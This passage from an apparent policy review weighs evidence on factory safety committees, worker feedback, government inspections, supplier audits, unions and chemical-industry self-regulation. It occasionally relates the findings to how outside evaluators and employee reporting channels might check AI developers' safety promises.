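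In the 62 factories with usable clinic logs, the share of workers who visited the clinic each day fell by 15 or 16 per cent, though the estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. But injuries recorded in official registers rose by about a quarter. That rise came from minor injuries and could easily be due to chance. Boudreau interprets these results to mean that the factories became somewhat safer while workers and committees reported more of the accidents that still happened. This fits the prediction that safer reporting channels should raise the number of reports at first.

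The committees seem to have worked mainly by sharing information. They met about 50% more often than the others, and their minutes dealt more with taking action. However, worker representatives did not report speaking more at meetings, and there was no clear sign that workers had gained bargaining power over safety. An active committee may help managers learn about hazards without giving employees much say over what to do about them.

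### Costs, and the quality of management

Boudreau found no detectable effect on wages or employment. After excluding a comparison factory that had partly shut down, she estimated that productivity rose by 4 to 6 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The data rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a fall in productivity of more than about 3 per cent. Factories could therefore improve safety without losing much output, at least in the first few months.

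Most of the benefit went to well-managed factories. Boudreau asked managers how often they met with workers about production and used the answers as a rough measure of management quality. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of factories and by 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the other half. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety improved by 0.23 and 0.06 standard deviations respectively, but that difference could be due to chance.

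In the worse half, an index of job satisfaction and mental well-being fell by 0.27 standard deviations. Boudreau suggests that when a committee changes nothing, workers may conclude that their employer is unwilling or unable to listen, though she cannot confirm this with her data. Pressure from customers thus did the least good where managers were least in the habit of talking to workers.

About four months after the intensive monitoring ended, compliance was still 0.22 standard deviations higher. The safety gain had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The comparison factories had been improving too, perhaps because many of their managers expected the programme to reach them, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The fall in job satisfaction had also disappeared.

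The Alliance's records made its programme look more successful than it was. Boudreau's team found that 13 of 36 committees in the programme had not carried out a risk assessment by the second visit, although the Alliance had recorded one for all 13. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so it cannot show whether active committees prevent deaths, let alone disasters like Rana Plaza. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

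### Anonymous feedback

Two experiments in Indian garment factories tried simpler forms of worker voice than a joint committee. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) randomly chose workers, just after a disappointing pay rise, to fill in an anonymous survey about job conditions, supervisors and overall satisfaction. The employer was Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made garments, which bases its factory wages on a minimum set largely by state governments, according to the researchers' Ideas for India article, *Expectations, wage hikes and worker voice*.

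Adhvaryu and colleagues found that the workers who took the survey were less likely to quit or miss work afterwards, particularly those most disappointed by the pay rise. This supports Hirschman's idea that people who can speak up are less inclined to leave. It also shows that letting workers voice a complaint can benefit an employer even when the complaint isn't resolved, since the survey did not change the pay rise.

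The second experiment gave randomly chosen workers a phone-based tool for sending anonymous messages directly to their employer. Only 5 per cent of them reported ever using it (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, *Sotto Voce*, 2021), but workers given the tool had 10 per cent lower quit rates and 5 per cent lower absenteeism than other workers. The researchers think that workers valued being able to complain even if they never did. If so, a hotline that receives few calls may still affect how employees behave. But quitting and absence are costs to the employer, and lower rates of both do not show that working conditions became safer.

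### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors are a useful comparison because they can demand changes without the employer's consent. California's workplace safety agency selected some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

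Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* notes that the injury figures came from the workers' compensation system. The figures therefore count claims, and an inspection might change how readily workers claim as well as how often they get hurt.

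The experiment tested inspections by an agency with legal authority, a stronger intervention than a survey or a private audit. Its results suggest that even occasional inspections can reduce harm without measurable damage to the business. Companies in both Gujarat and California had reason to think a bad finding would have consequences for them.

### Applying the results to AI developers

None of these experiments assigned a voluntary promise at random. In Gujarat, Bangladesh and California, courts or legislatures had already imposed the duties, and the experiments varied how closely those duties were enforced. The garment buyers had volunteered to enforce them, but their suppliers had little choice. The results are therefore evidence about monitoring and worker voice, but they do not show what a promise does when nobody enforces it.

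The Gujarat reform also depended on a quantity that two people could measure separately and compare with a legal limit. An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a chimney, because a saved copy does not change between visits. If two evaluators run the same test and get the same result, both have probably reported honestly. But they could both miss the danger if the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. In most cases, the developer also sets its own threshold.

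Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the reform could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and each needs access that only the developer can give. It also matters who receives the report. Under the White House Accord, the external auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, whereas an auditor in Gujarat reported to an agency that could have a plant's electricity cut off.

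There are too few frontier developers for a randomised experiment across companies, but the survey at Shahi shows that a single large employer can be enough for some questions. An AI company could open a new reporting channel to randomly chosen teams first, or let outsiders repeat a randomly chosen fifth of its safety tests. Employees would talk to colleagues in other teams, which would make it harder to compare teams that have the channel with teams that don't. The company would also have to commit, before seeing the results, to publishing them.

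## Statistical studies of factory codes and audits in supply chains

Brands and auditing firms hold records of tens of thousands of factory visits, far more than any field experiment could cover. But the factories are not a random sample, and nearly all of them already worked under a code. The records are therefore good evidence of where auditors find the most violations, but much weaker evidence of whether a code had any effect.

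In these studies, one company also makes the promise and another has to keep it. A clothing brand tells the public that its shirts come from decent workplaces, then requires decent conditions in its contracts with factories it doesn't own. An AI company that promises to test its models has to do the work itself. The factory studies may therefore understate what a company can achieve when it controls the conduct directly, but they may also overstate this, because a brand has less to lose by criticising a supplier than a company has by criticising itself.

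### From the code to the return visit

Most supplier codes are similar, drawing on the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, and requiring suppliers to obey local law. *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2013) reports that every company in the American Fortune 500 had adopted one. Adoption therefore reveals almost nothing about how large companies differ.

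To enforce the code, the brand sends its own staff, a commercial auditing firm or a non-profit to the factory. *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?*, by Egels-Zandén and Lindholm, describes the unusually thorough audits run by the Fair Wear Foundation, a Dutch non-profit. One local specialist interviews workers, another checks health and safety, and a third reviews the documents. Before the visit, they talk to local groups that know the industry and interview workers away from the factory, without managers present. Managers know the date in advance. During the visit, the team inspects the premises, reads the records and questions managers and workers. An audit takes nine and a half person-days on average.

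The auditors check the factory against 53 items in eight areas, from forced labour to employment contracts, and record each failing as a "remark". The brand is then supposed to work with the factory on corrective action, and a later audit shows whether the problems have gone. Among factories that Fair Wear audited more than once, the average gap between the two visits was 26 months. Ordinary commercial audits are often much quicker, and many leave out the off-site interviews, so the auditors depend on what management gives them.

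### What a count of violations measures

Most of the large studies measure conditions by counting the violations that auditors record. That count depends on both how many violations there are and what share of them the auditor finds, so it can be very misleading.

| | Actual violations | Share the auditor finds | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Second audit: better conditions, better auditor | 30 | 50% | 15 |
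| Second audit: same conditions, managers hide more | 40 | 15% | 6 |

In the second row, the factory has removed a quarter of its violations, yet its recorded count is 50 per cent higher. A brand that rewards suppliers for low counts would favour the factory in the third row, whose count is 40 per cent lower even though it has removed no violations.

Researchers seldom know what share of violations an auditor found. Engineers in the Gujarat experiment could measure the same chimney again, but researchers can't go back and observe last month's unpaid overtime. Even honest auditors count differently. Some of Fair Wear's auditors listed minor faults one by one, while others grouped them under a few headings, so Egels-Zandén and Lindholm also graded each area from 0 to 3 by seriousness. For forced labour, a factory with no written policy scored 1, one that fined workers for refusing overtime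 scored 2, and one that locked the doors or confiscated identity papers scored 3.

Factory managers also regularly falsify records and coach workers on what to tell auditors, according to research reviewed by Egels-Zandén and Merk in *Private regulation and trade union rights*. To get around this deception, Egels-Zandén talked to more than 100 workers at nine Chinese toy factories that supplied Swedish companies. In 2004, none of the factories complied with the companies' codes, and two-thirds violated all but one of the standards he examined.

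Five years later he went back to the same factories and found real improvement. According to Vandenbroucke's (2023) systematic review, *The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct*, he linked it to repeated audits, closer surveillance by the buyers, more trust between buyers and suppliers, and outside factors. So a factory that begins by faking compliance may still change later. Nine factories are too few to show how often that happens, and without similar factories that had no code, it isn't possible to separate the buyers' influence from the outside factors.

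### Who does the audit and who pays for it

Toffel and colleagues obtained records of 31,915 audits that one of the world's largest auditing firms conducted at 14,922 workplaces in 43 countries between 2004 and 2009. The firm worked for 689 clients, in industries including clothing, electronics, toys and food. Auditors recorded an average of about seven violations per visit.

Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer or an intermediary such as an agent paid. Auditors who need their clients' business might go easy on them, which would explain this pattern, but it could also arise because factories confident of passing may be more willing to pay for their own audits. The Gujarat results make leniency a more plausible explanation, although the audit records alone don't prove it.

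Audits that took more staff time also recorded more violations. Larger and more complicated factories need longer visits and have more that can go wrong, so this doesn't show that longer visits find more. The researchers used staff time as a substitute for factory size because the firm's database had no direct measure of size.

Auditors' training also seems to matter. Short and colleagues (2020) studied 8,677 audits of 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries, and Vandenbroucke lists three conditions under which they found improvement: trained auditors, pressure from surrounding institutions, and buyers who worry about their reputation. A better auditor should find more violations in an unchanged factory, so a falling count is more convincing evidence of improvement when well-trained auditors made both visits than when the second team was less skilled than the first.

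Vandenbroucke also considers private firms' audits less reliable than audits by public bodies such as the ILO or under the control of non-profits such as Fair Wear, because the money for the latter comes from other sources and the brands' interests are less likely to bias them.

### The countries where factories follow codes

Toffel and colleagues mainly examined which laws and institutions go with fewer violations. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's press freedom went with 1.8 fewer violations per audit, after controlling for national wealth, industry, the quality of government and who paid for the audit.

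Strict national employment laws made no detectable difference by themselves, but they did in combination with international labour treaties. Among countries with relatively weak employment laws, the model predicts 11.0 violations per audit where the government has ratified very few treaties and 6.5 where it has ratified the most. Among countries with stronger laws, the corresponding figures are 12.3 and 4.2.

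Factories in countries with many international campaign groups did not have fewer violations overall. In developing countries they had slightly more, perhaps because campaigners go where conditions are worst. But press freedom was associated with a larger reduction in violations where there were many campaign groups, which makes sense if campaigners need newspapers that can print what they find.

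The largest difference was linked to the buyer's home country. Toffel and colleagues counted how often newspapers there mentioned "child labor", and an increase of one standard deviation went with 3.7 fewer violations at the supplier, more than half the average count. Buyers who fear bad publicity may push their suppliers to improve. They may also choose better factories to begin with, which would protect the brand without improving any factory. The study can't separate these explanations because it compares different factories rather than following the same ones over time.

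The study also can't show what codes contribute, because every factory in it was under audit. Its evidence is about the conditions in which a code is likely to go with good behaviour. According to Vandenbroucke, a later version with 44,383 audits also found better compliance under certain conditions. A smaller study of 484 audits at 261 Hewlett-Packard production sites linked better compliance to local regulators, civil freedoms and a free press. Toffel and colleagues conclude that private codes work best alongside law and public scrutiny and are a poor replacement for them. This is a reason to doubt that an AI company's promise will do as much in a country where journalists can't report a breach.

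### Whether audited factories improve

The best-known study that follows factories over time is by Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), who used Nike's own ratings of 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm report that only about 20 per cent of the factories improved, almost half did not change, and 36 per cent got worse, even though Nike had a reputation for investing heavily in audits. Locke and colleagues argued that monitoring would do more if buyers also dealt with the causes of violations, for instance by helping suppliers schedule work better.

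Nike employed the people who rated the factories, so its interests might have influenced the scores. The analysis also relied on a single overall percentage for each factory, so an unchanged score could mean that a factory had fixed nothing, or that it had fixed its old problems while new ones appeared.

Egels-Zandén and Lindholm tried to overcome both weaknesses by using Fair Wear's records. They had 288 audit reports from 2004 to 2012, covering 229 factories, 43 of which had been audited more than once. Those 43 were mostly in China, Tunisia, Turkey and Macedonia, and half had fewer than 190 workers.

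The average number of remarks fell by 15 per cent, from 22.1 to 18.8. The combined seriousness grade, on which 24 is the worst possible score, fell from 12.3 to 10.6. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.005), but they were modest for a period of more than two years.

The researchers found little change in individual areas that they could distinguish from chance. Remarks about child labour fell from 0.93 to 0.56 per factory, and every factory where auditors had found children working had improved by the second visit. More workers had received employment contracts, but working hours barely changed. The researchers scored each of the eight areas in three ways, and two of the resulting 24 tests were significant. Roughly one would be expected to appear significant even if no factory had changed, so the overall improvement is better established than the improvement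 in any particular area.

The small average change conceals a lot of movement in both directions.

| Area | Factories whose grade improved | Factories whose grade declined |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | 14% | 14% |
| Discrimination | 30% | 9% |
| Child labour | 23% | 9% |
| Unions and committees | 26% | 14% |
| Wages | 21% | 16% |
| Working hours | 19% | 12% |
| Health and safety | 26% | 19% |
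| Employment contracts | 35% | 12% |

Egels-Zandén and Lindholm think people who run audit programmes believe in them more than the averages justify because a manager who returns to a factory looks first at the old list of problems and sees that many have gone. New violations in areas that were fine last time are easier to overlook, or seem to call for more audits. The researchers conclude that codes can correct violations but are bad at keeping a compliant factory compliant. They suggest that brands' demands for lower prices and faster delivery may push factories back into violation.

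Some of the movement in grades may come from changes of auditor. A factory's grade can fall under a stricter auditor or rise under a more lenient one even if the factory has not changed. The study also had no comparison group. Without the audits, conditions might still have improved by 15 per cent, or they might have deteriorated.

The data also leave out improvements made before the first audit. These may be a factory's biggest, because some buyers demand compliance before they place an order. This could explain why gains over time are small even though other studies find better conditions in factories exposed to codes. For example, Oka found in ILO audits of Cambodian factories that suppliers to reputation-conscious buyers complied more than other suppliers, though those buyers may also have picked factories that were already better.

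The study found that codes achieved something under Fair Wear, but it leaves open whether weaker programmes achieve anything. Fair Wear's audits are among the most rigorous in the industry, and brands that accept such scrutiny are probably more committed than most. If codes had achieved nothing even here, it would have been reasonable to expect little from weaker programmes.

### Blocked exits and suppressed unions

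Barrientos and Smith (2007) popularised the distinction between outcome standards and process rights. They studied 11 companies in the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, unions and charities, and 23 of those companies' suppliers in Africa, Asia and South America. Codes did most for outcome standards such as health and safety, and least for the process rights to join a union and bargain collectively. The researchers found no case in which a code had led to a wage rise through a collective agreement.

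Audit findings show a similar imbalance. Auditors found that none of the 229 factories in the Fair Wear data fully complied with the health and safety rules. They made remarks about working hours at 88 per cent and about wages at 81 per cent. They recorded discrimination against union members or interference in a union at only 4 per cent, harassment at 2 per cent and sex discrimination at 12 per cent. People with local knowledge had told the same auditors that all three were high risks in those countries. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm conclude that the auditors probably missed most of these violations.

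An auditor can photograph a blocked fire exit, but union suppression often leaves no visible evidence except the absence of a union. The auditor has to work out whether the workers didn't want one or were afraid to form one. A Bangladeshi worker quoted by Egels-Zandén and Merk said that management had informers and would dismiss anyone involved in union activity within days, so workers didn't even talk about it. In a factory like that, an auditor is likely to hear less the more managers have frightened the workers.

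Documents can be just as misleading. Managers may have set up the union that signed a collective agreement, so the agreement doesn't prove that workers are free to organise. Many auditors rely on substitutes that are easier to check, such as a suggestion box, a complaints procedure or a health and safety committee. A factory can have all of these and still dismiss anyone who tries to start a union. Some managers create worker committees to keep unions out.

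Anner's study of 805 audits by the Fair Labor Association, an American monitoring group, also found that auditors rarely detected violations of the right to organise. Factories fully corrected only about a third of those they did detect, the lowest rate for any kind of violation. Anner blamed companies' influence over the association. He argued that brands gain more in reputation from safer buildings than from stronger unions, and that stronger unions would weaken brands' control over production.

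Fair Wear is a good test of whether company influence explains why auditors find few violations, because its board is split equally between industry associations and labour organisations, and its auditors interview workers away from the factory. Its auditors still found few violations. Company influence may make the problem worse, but removing it doesn't seem to be enough. Auditors who spend a few days at a factory may never gain enough trust for frightened workers to talk.

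Detecting a violation is less useful when the supplier has little incentive to correct it. A factory can clear boxes from an exit at almost no cost, but managers expect a union to challenge their control for years, even if accepting one may cost little at first. Egels-Zandén and Merk point out that buyers rarely reward suppliers for respecting union rights, and that buyers' demands for low prices and short deadlines often discourage it. Some buyers, such as Walmart, have also opposed unions in their own shops, which gives suppliers a reason to doubt that these buyers take the rule seriously.

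A company's adoption of a code is now almost no evidence of how its suppliers treat workers. In 2001, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that only 30 per cent of 246 codes mentioned the right to organise and bargain. By the time Egels-Zandén and Merk wrote, almost every serious code included it. But they found no matching change in factories, which makes this an industry-wide case of policy–practice decoupling.

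If auditors miss most violations of union rights, audit data can't show whether codes improve those rights. Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter (2022), in *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks*, instead surveyed managers and workers face to face at 139 suppliers in Brazil and Kenya, in farming, manufacturing and services. They found no evidence that workers were better able to organise and act together where a supplier had adopted labour standards, or where workers knew about those standards.

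The survey did find weak evidence that standards gave workers more influence over minor matters, such as whether managers consulted them and responded. Even this depended on workers knowing about the standards, for instance through training, and employers could withdraw the improvements at will. The survey compared suppliers with and without standards rather than following suppliers as they adopted them, so it can't rule out every selection effect. But its results make poor auditing alone a less likely explanation for the disappointing results for process rights.

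Likewise, an outsider can easily confirm that an AI company has a hotline but will struggle to find out whether its engineers feel able to use it.

### Whether codes need unions

Several studies find that factories follow codes more closely when they have a union. In the largest, Bird and colleagues (2019) examined 8,323 audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries, covering working hours, minimum wages and health and safety. According to Vandenbroucke's summary, the presence of a union was one of the conditions that made codes more effective. Whether workers earned piece rates (pay per item finished) also mattered.

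Oka's study of 579 Cambodian garment exporters between 2006 and 2013 is especially useful because its compliance data came from an ILO programme rather than from the brands. Factories with a union complied more, but having several unions made no difference. An earlier study of 344 Cambodian factories also linked compliance to unions. In Peru, Schuster and Maertens interviewed 592 people in farming villages and again found that unions mattered. Codes there brought no substantial improvement overall; they made workers more likely to receive the minimum wage but did not raise wages in general.

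A union could make a code work better by noticing violations every day, whereas an auditor comes once a year or less. It can also protect the people who report them. But the causation could run the other way, because a union is more likely to survive in a factory whose managers already respect the law. None of these studies assigned unions to factories at random, and it is hard to imagine one that could.

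Unions might also raise the number of violations recorded, because workers who feel safe report more of them. The studies still found better compliance at unionised factories, so the true difference may be larger than the recorded one.

Taken with the evidence on process rights, these findings suggest that codes work better where workers are organised, but codes do little to help workers organise. A brand that wanted its code to work would therefore have to protect unions in some way other than a standard audit. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to give employees a protected role in checking whether it keeps its promises, instead of relying only on an evaluator's visits.

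### How much of the research has a comparison group

Vandenbroucke screened 1,953 papers and found 33 with evidence on how supplier codes affect working conditions. Ten found little or no improvement, and five found codes effective overall, with reservations. Most of the rest found that codes helped with some rights, or only under certain conditions. Eight found a convincing benefit for health and safety. In her breakdown by type of right, no study found a specific benefit for freedom of association or working hours, and two found that codes had made conditions worse in some respects.

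Counting studies this way gives a study of two Mexican factories the same weight as one with tens of thousands of audits. The 33 studies also used very different methods. Sixteen analysed audit reports, which can miss violations that factories hide, and 25 used interviews or surveys, in which workers may fear retaliation and managers may want to look good. Some did both. Vandenbroucke singles out a study of 192 Indonesian factories because it compared factories under codes with others that had none, but even there it was unclear whether the codes had caused the differences.

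In *Driving decent work*, Skalidou and Oya (2024) reviewed research on company codes, certification schemes and joint agreements in farming and clothing, looking for credible estimates of what would have happened without the programme. Only 41 of the 152 reports that met their criteria (27 per cent) contained such evidence, and 19 of those 41 covered clothing.

Organisations that promote or set sustainability standards, including the Rainforest Alliance, commissioned the review, though they described it as independent. Their involvement is a reason to read favourable conclusions carefully, but it does little to explain why so few studies had a good comparison group.

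Most of the clothing studies with a comparison group examine either the safety reforms that followed Rana Plaza or Better Work, rather than an ordinary company code. The ILO runs Better Work with the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank. Its inspectors assess factories against national law and ILO standards, and its staff train and advise them. The programme grew out of a 1999 trade agreement that made Cambodia's access to the American clothing market depend on better factory conditions, so factories had much more at stake than one brand's approval. There is much less evidence of this quality on the codes most brands have, which use commercial auditors and have no government backing.

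## Statistical studies of self-regulation and employee reporting in other industries

A company that joins its industry's safety programme has to change its own conduct rather than a supplier's. Many similar companies usually stay out, which gives researchers the comparison group that most factory studies lack. The best-documented programme is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from all but the smallest plants since 1987, so researchers can measure members and non-members in the same way.

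### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, the decade of the Bhopal accident. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

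Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

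Members also had to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

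The programme spread anyway, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers copy it. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that nobody at the time had shown that the programme reduced accidents.

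### Members' toxic releases

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that were members in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than their size and branch of industry would predict. This fits the theory that weak codes attract poor performers, although large, well-known companies also have more reason to join because their industry's bad reputation can harm them more.

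After 1990, members improved more slowly than similar non-members. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies. The estimate still pointed towards slower improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

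Toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the industry. In the company-level results, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rate rose by about 2. A report on members alone would have missed this difference and could have credited the programme with the fall in releases. The industry still publishes members-only figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that members' rate of employee injuries and illnesses has fallen by 26 per cent since 2017. That is weak evidence of the programme's effect without comparable figures for other companies.

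King and Lenox suggest an explanation more favourable to the programme: it may have directed critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly among non-members, and comparing the two groups would make the programme look ineffective. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

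### Separating the programme from the companies that joined it

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argued that King and Lenox had used unreliable production data, in which a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They instead used employment data for 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and addressed the selection effect with *instrumental variables*. An instrument is a factor that makes a company more likely to join but can affect the outcome only through joining.

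If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to be in the programme. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant gets cleaner, the programme is the likely cause. The argument fails if Dow transfers what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks gave no sign of this, but such checks cannot prove that an instrument is valid. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used as an instrument whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

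Without the correction, members' plants released roughly 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. With it, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was indistinguishable from zero. The 95 per cent range ran from 2 per cent less pollution to 12 per cent more. Most of the original gap was therefore a selection effect.

The two researchers later analysed a larger set of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership had raised a plant's pollution by about 16 per cent. The estimate changed so much between versions that it is hard to rely on for the size of any harm. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

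### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety after examining 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for selection, the researchers estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

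This result is weaker than it looks. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so if the programme had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate this large up to one time in ten. It also implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Members did tend to run larger and more polluting plants, but the estimate of such a wide gap depends heavily on the instrument. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

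The instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these, so a company with many of them would have less extra work to do if it joined and was expected to be more willing to do so. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues used the same instrument but expected companies facing this expense to be less willing to join. The method works in either case, provided that the pollutants themselves don't affect accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that they don't, because equipment that captures fumes doesn't prevent falls or explosions. But companies handling more hazardous chemicals may differ in other ways that affect safety.

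If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the likely reason is that preventing accidents is more profitable. An accident brings lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and property damage, which studies of the industry estimate at about $26 million. Management attention can prevent some accidents quite cheaply, whereas cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant. Several of the toxic chemicals were also unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less of them.

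Companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, so it is unclear how much the programme added. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that it drew senior managers' attention to accident prevention, which they had neglected. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and those from leading companies pressed companies that lagged behind at regional meetings. By the same logic, an AI developer's promise to protect its model weights from theft may have more effect than a promise to prevent harm to strangers, because the developer suffers directly from a theft.

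The benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

### Adding outside certification

In 2002 the association decided to require members to get certificates from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Companies had until the end of 2007 to get their first certificate and had to renew it every three years. This was a useful test of third-party monitoring because the programme already existed and only the checking changed.

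Researchers compared changes in emissions and accidents at members' plants after 2005 with changes at non-members' plants over the same years. This *difference-in-differences* method removes fixed differences between the groups, but it can mislead if their trends would have differed anyway. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used it on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft had found a large fall, according to Li and colleagues' 2014 paper. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

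The result for accidents is weak evidence that certification fails. The 2014 version of the study covered only 150 accidents over sixteen years, about 55 of them at members' plants, and just six of those years came after certification began, so it could have missed even a sizeable improvement.

The result for emissions is harder to dismiss, but differences between the two schemes can explain why it seems to conflict with the Gujarat experiment. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution itself and were backed by a regulator, while Responsible Care's certifiers examined management practices. Its codes also let each company choose its own targets, so a company could be certified for a well-run system with unambitious targets.

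In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need impartial evaluation. He and Lenox had earlier contrasted Responsible Care with peer review among nuclear operators, which had the backing of a government regulator.

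| Study | Outcome | Years | Main way of handling selection | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxic releases | 1987–1996 | Comparing each company with itself | No benefit; possibly slower improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Air pollution per employee | 1988–2001 | Instruments, such as conditions at a company's other plants | No reduction; an increase in later work |
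| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Serious accidents | 1988–2001 | Instrument based on hazardous air pollutants | Fewer accidents, but the size is very uncertain |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Emissions after certification | 1996–2010 | Change at members compared with change at non-members, plus instruments | None detected |
| Li and colleagues | Accidents after certification | 1996–2010 | Change at members compared with change at non-members | None detected |

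### Voluntary programmes run by government

Governments also invite companies to make promises. By 2013 the EPA's website listed more than 40 partnership programmes with over 13,000 participants. The agency's most studied programme, 33/50, began in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half.

Releases did fall, but researchers disagree about whether the programme was responsible. As Innes and Sam (2008) recount, a 1999 study credited it with significant reductions, while Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes over time that made non-participants cleaner too. Li and colleagues' 2014 review cites several studies that found the programme effective, and another that found no reduction in several key industries when it weighted the chemicals by their danger to health.

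Reviews of voluntary environmental programmes give little reason to expect large gains. Morgenstern and Pizer (2007) collected evaluations from the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check*, and the improvements evaluators could attribute to the programmes were mostly modest. Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, pooled the results of earlier American studies and found that participants did not improve more than non-participants. Participants compared especially badly in programmes that relied on self-monitoring. Self-monitoring may let companies relax their efforts, or companies that are unlikely to improve may choose the programmes with the least checking.

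Outside checks have worked better in some other schemes. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved after certification. Like Responsible Care certification, ISO 14001 covers management systems rather than pollution levels, so that focus can't fully explain why certification disappointed in Responsible Care. The difference may be that plants seek ISO certification one by one, often to satisfy a customer, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members at once.

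### Working out which pledged actions were new

All these studies estimate a programme's effect indirectly, by using non-members to show what members would have done without it. That is impossible when nearly every large company signs, or when each company promises something different. England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, had the second problem because food and drink companies, among others, chose from a menu of pledges on matters such as salt, calorie labelling and alcohol. They then submitted plans and yearly progress reports to the government.

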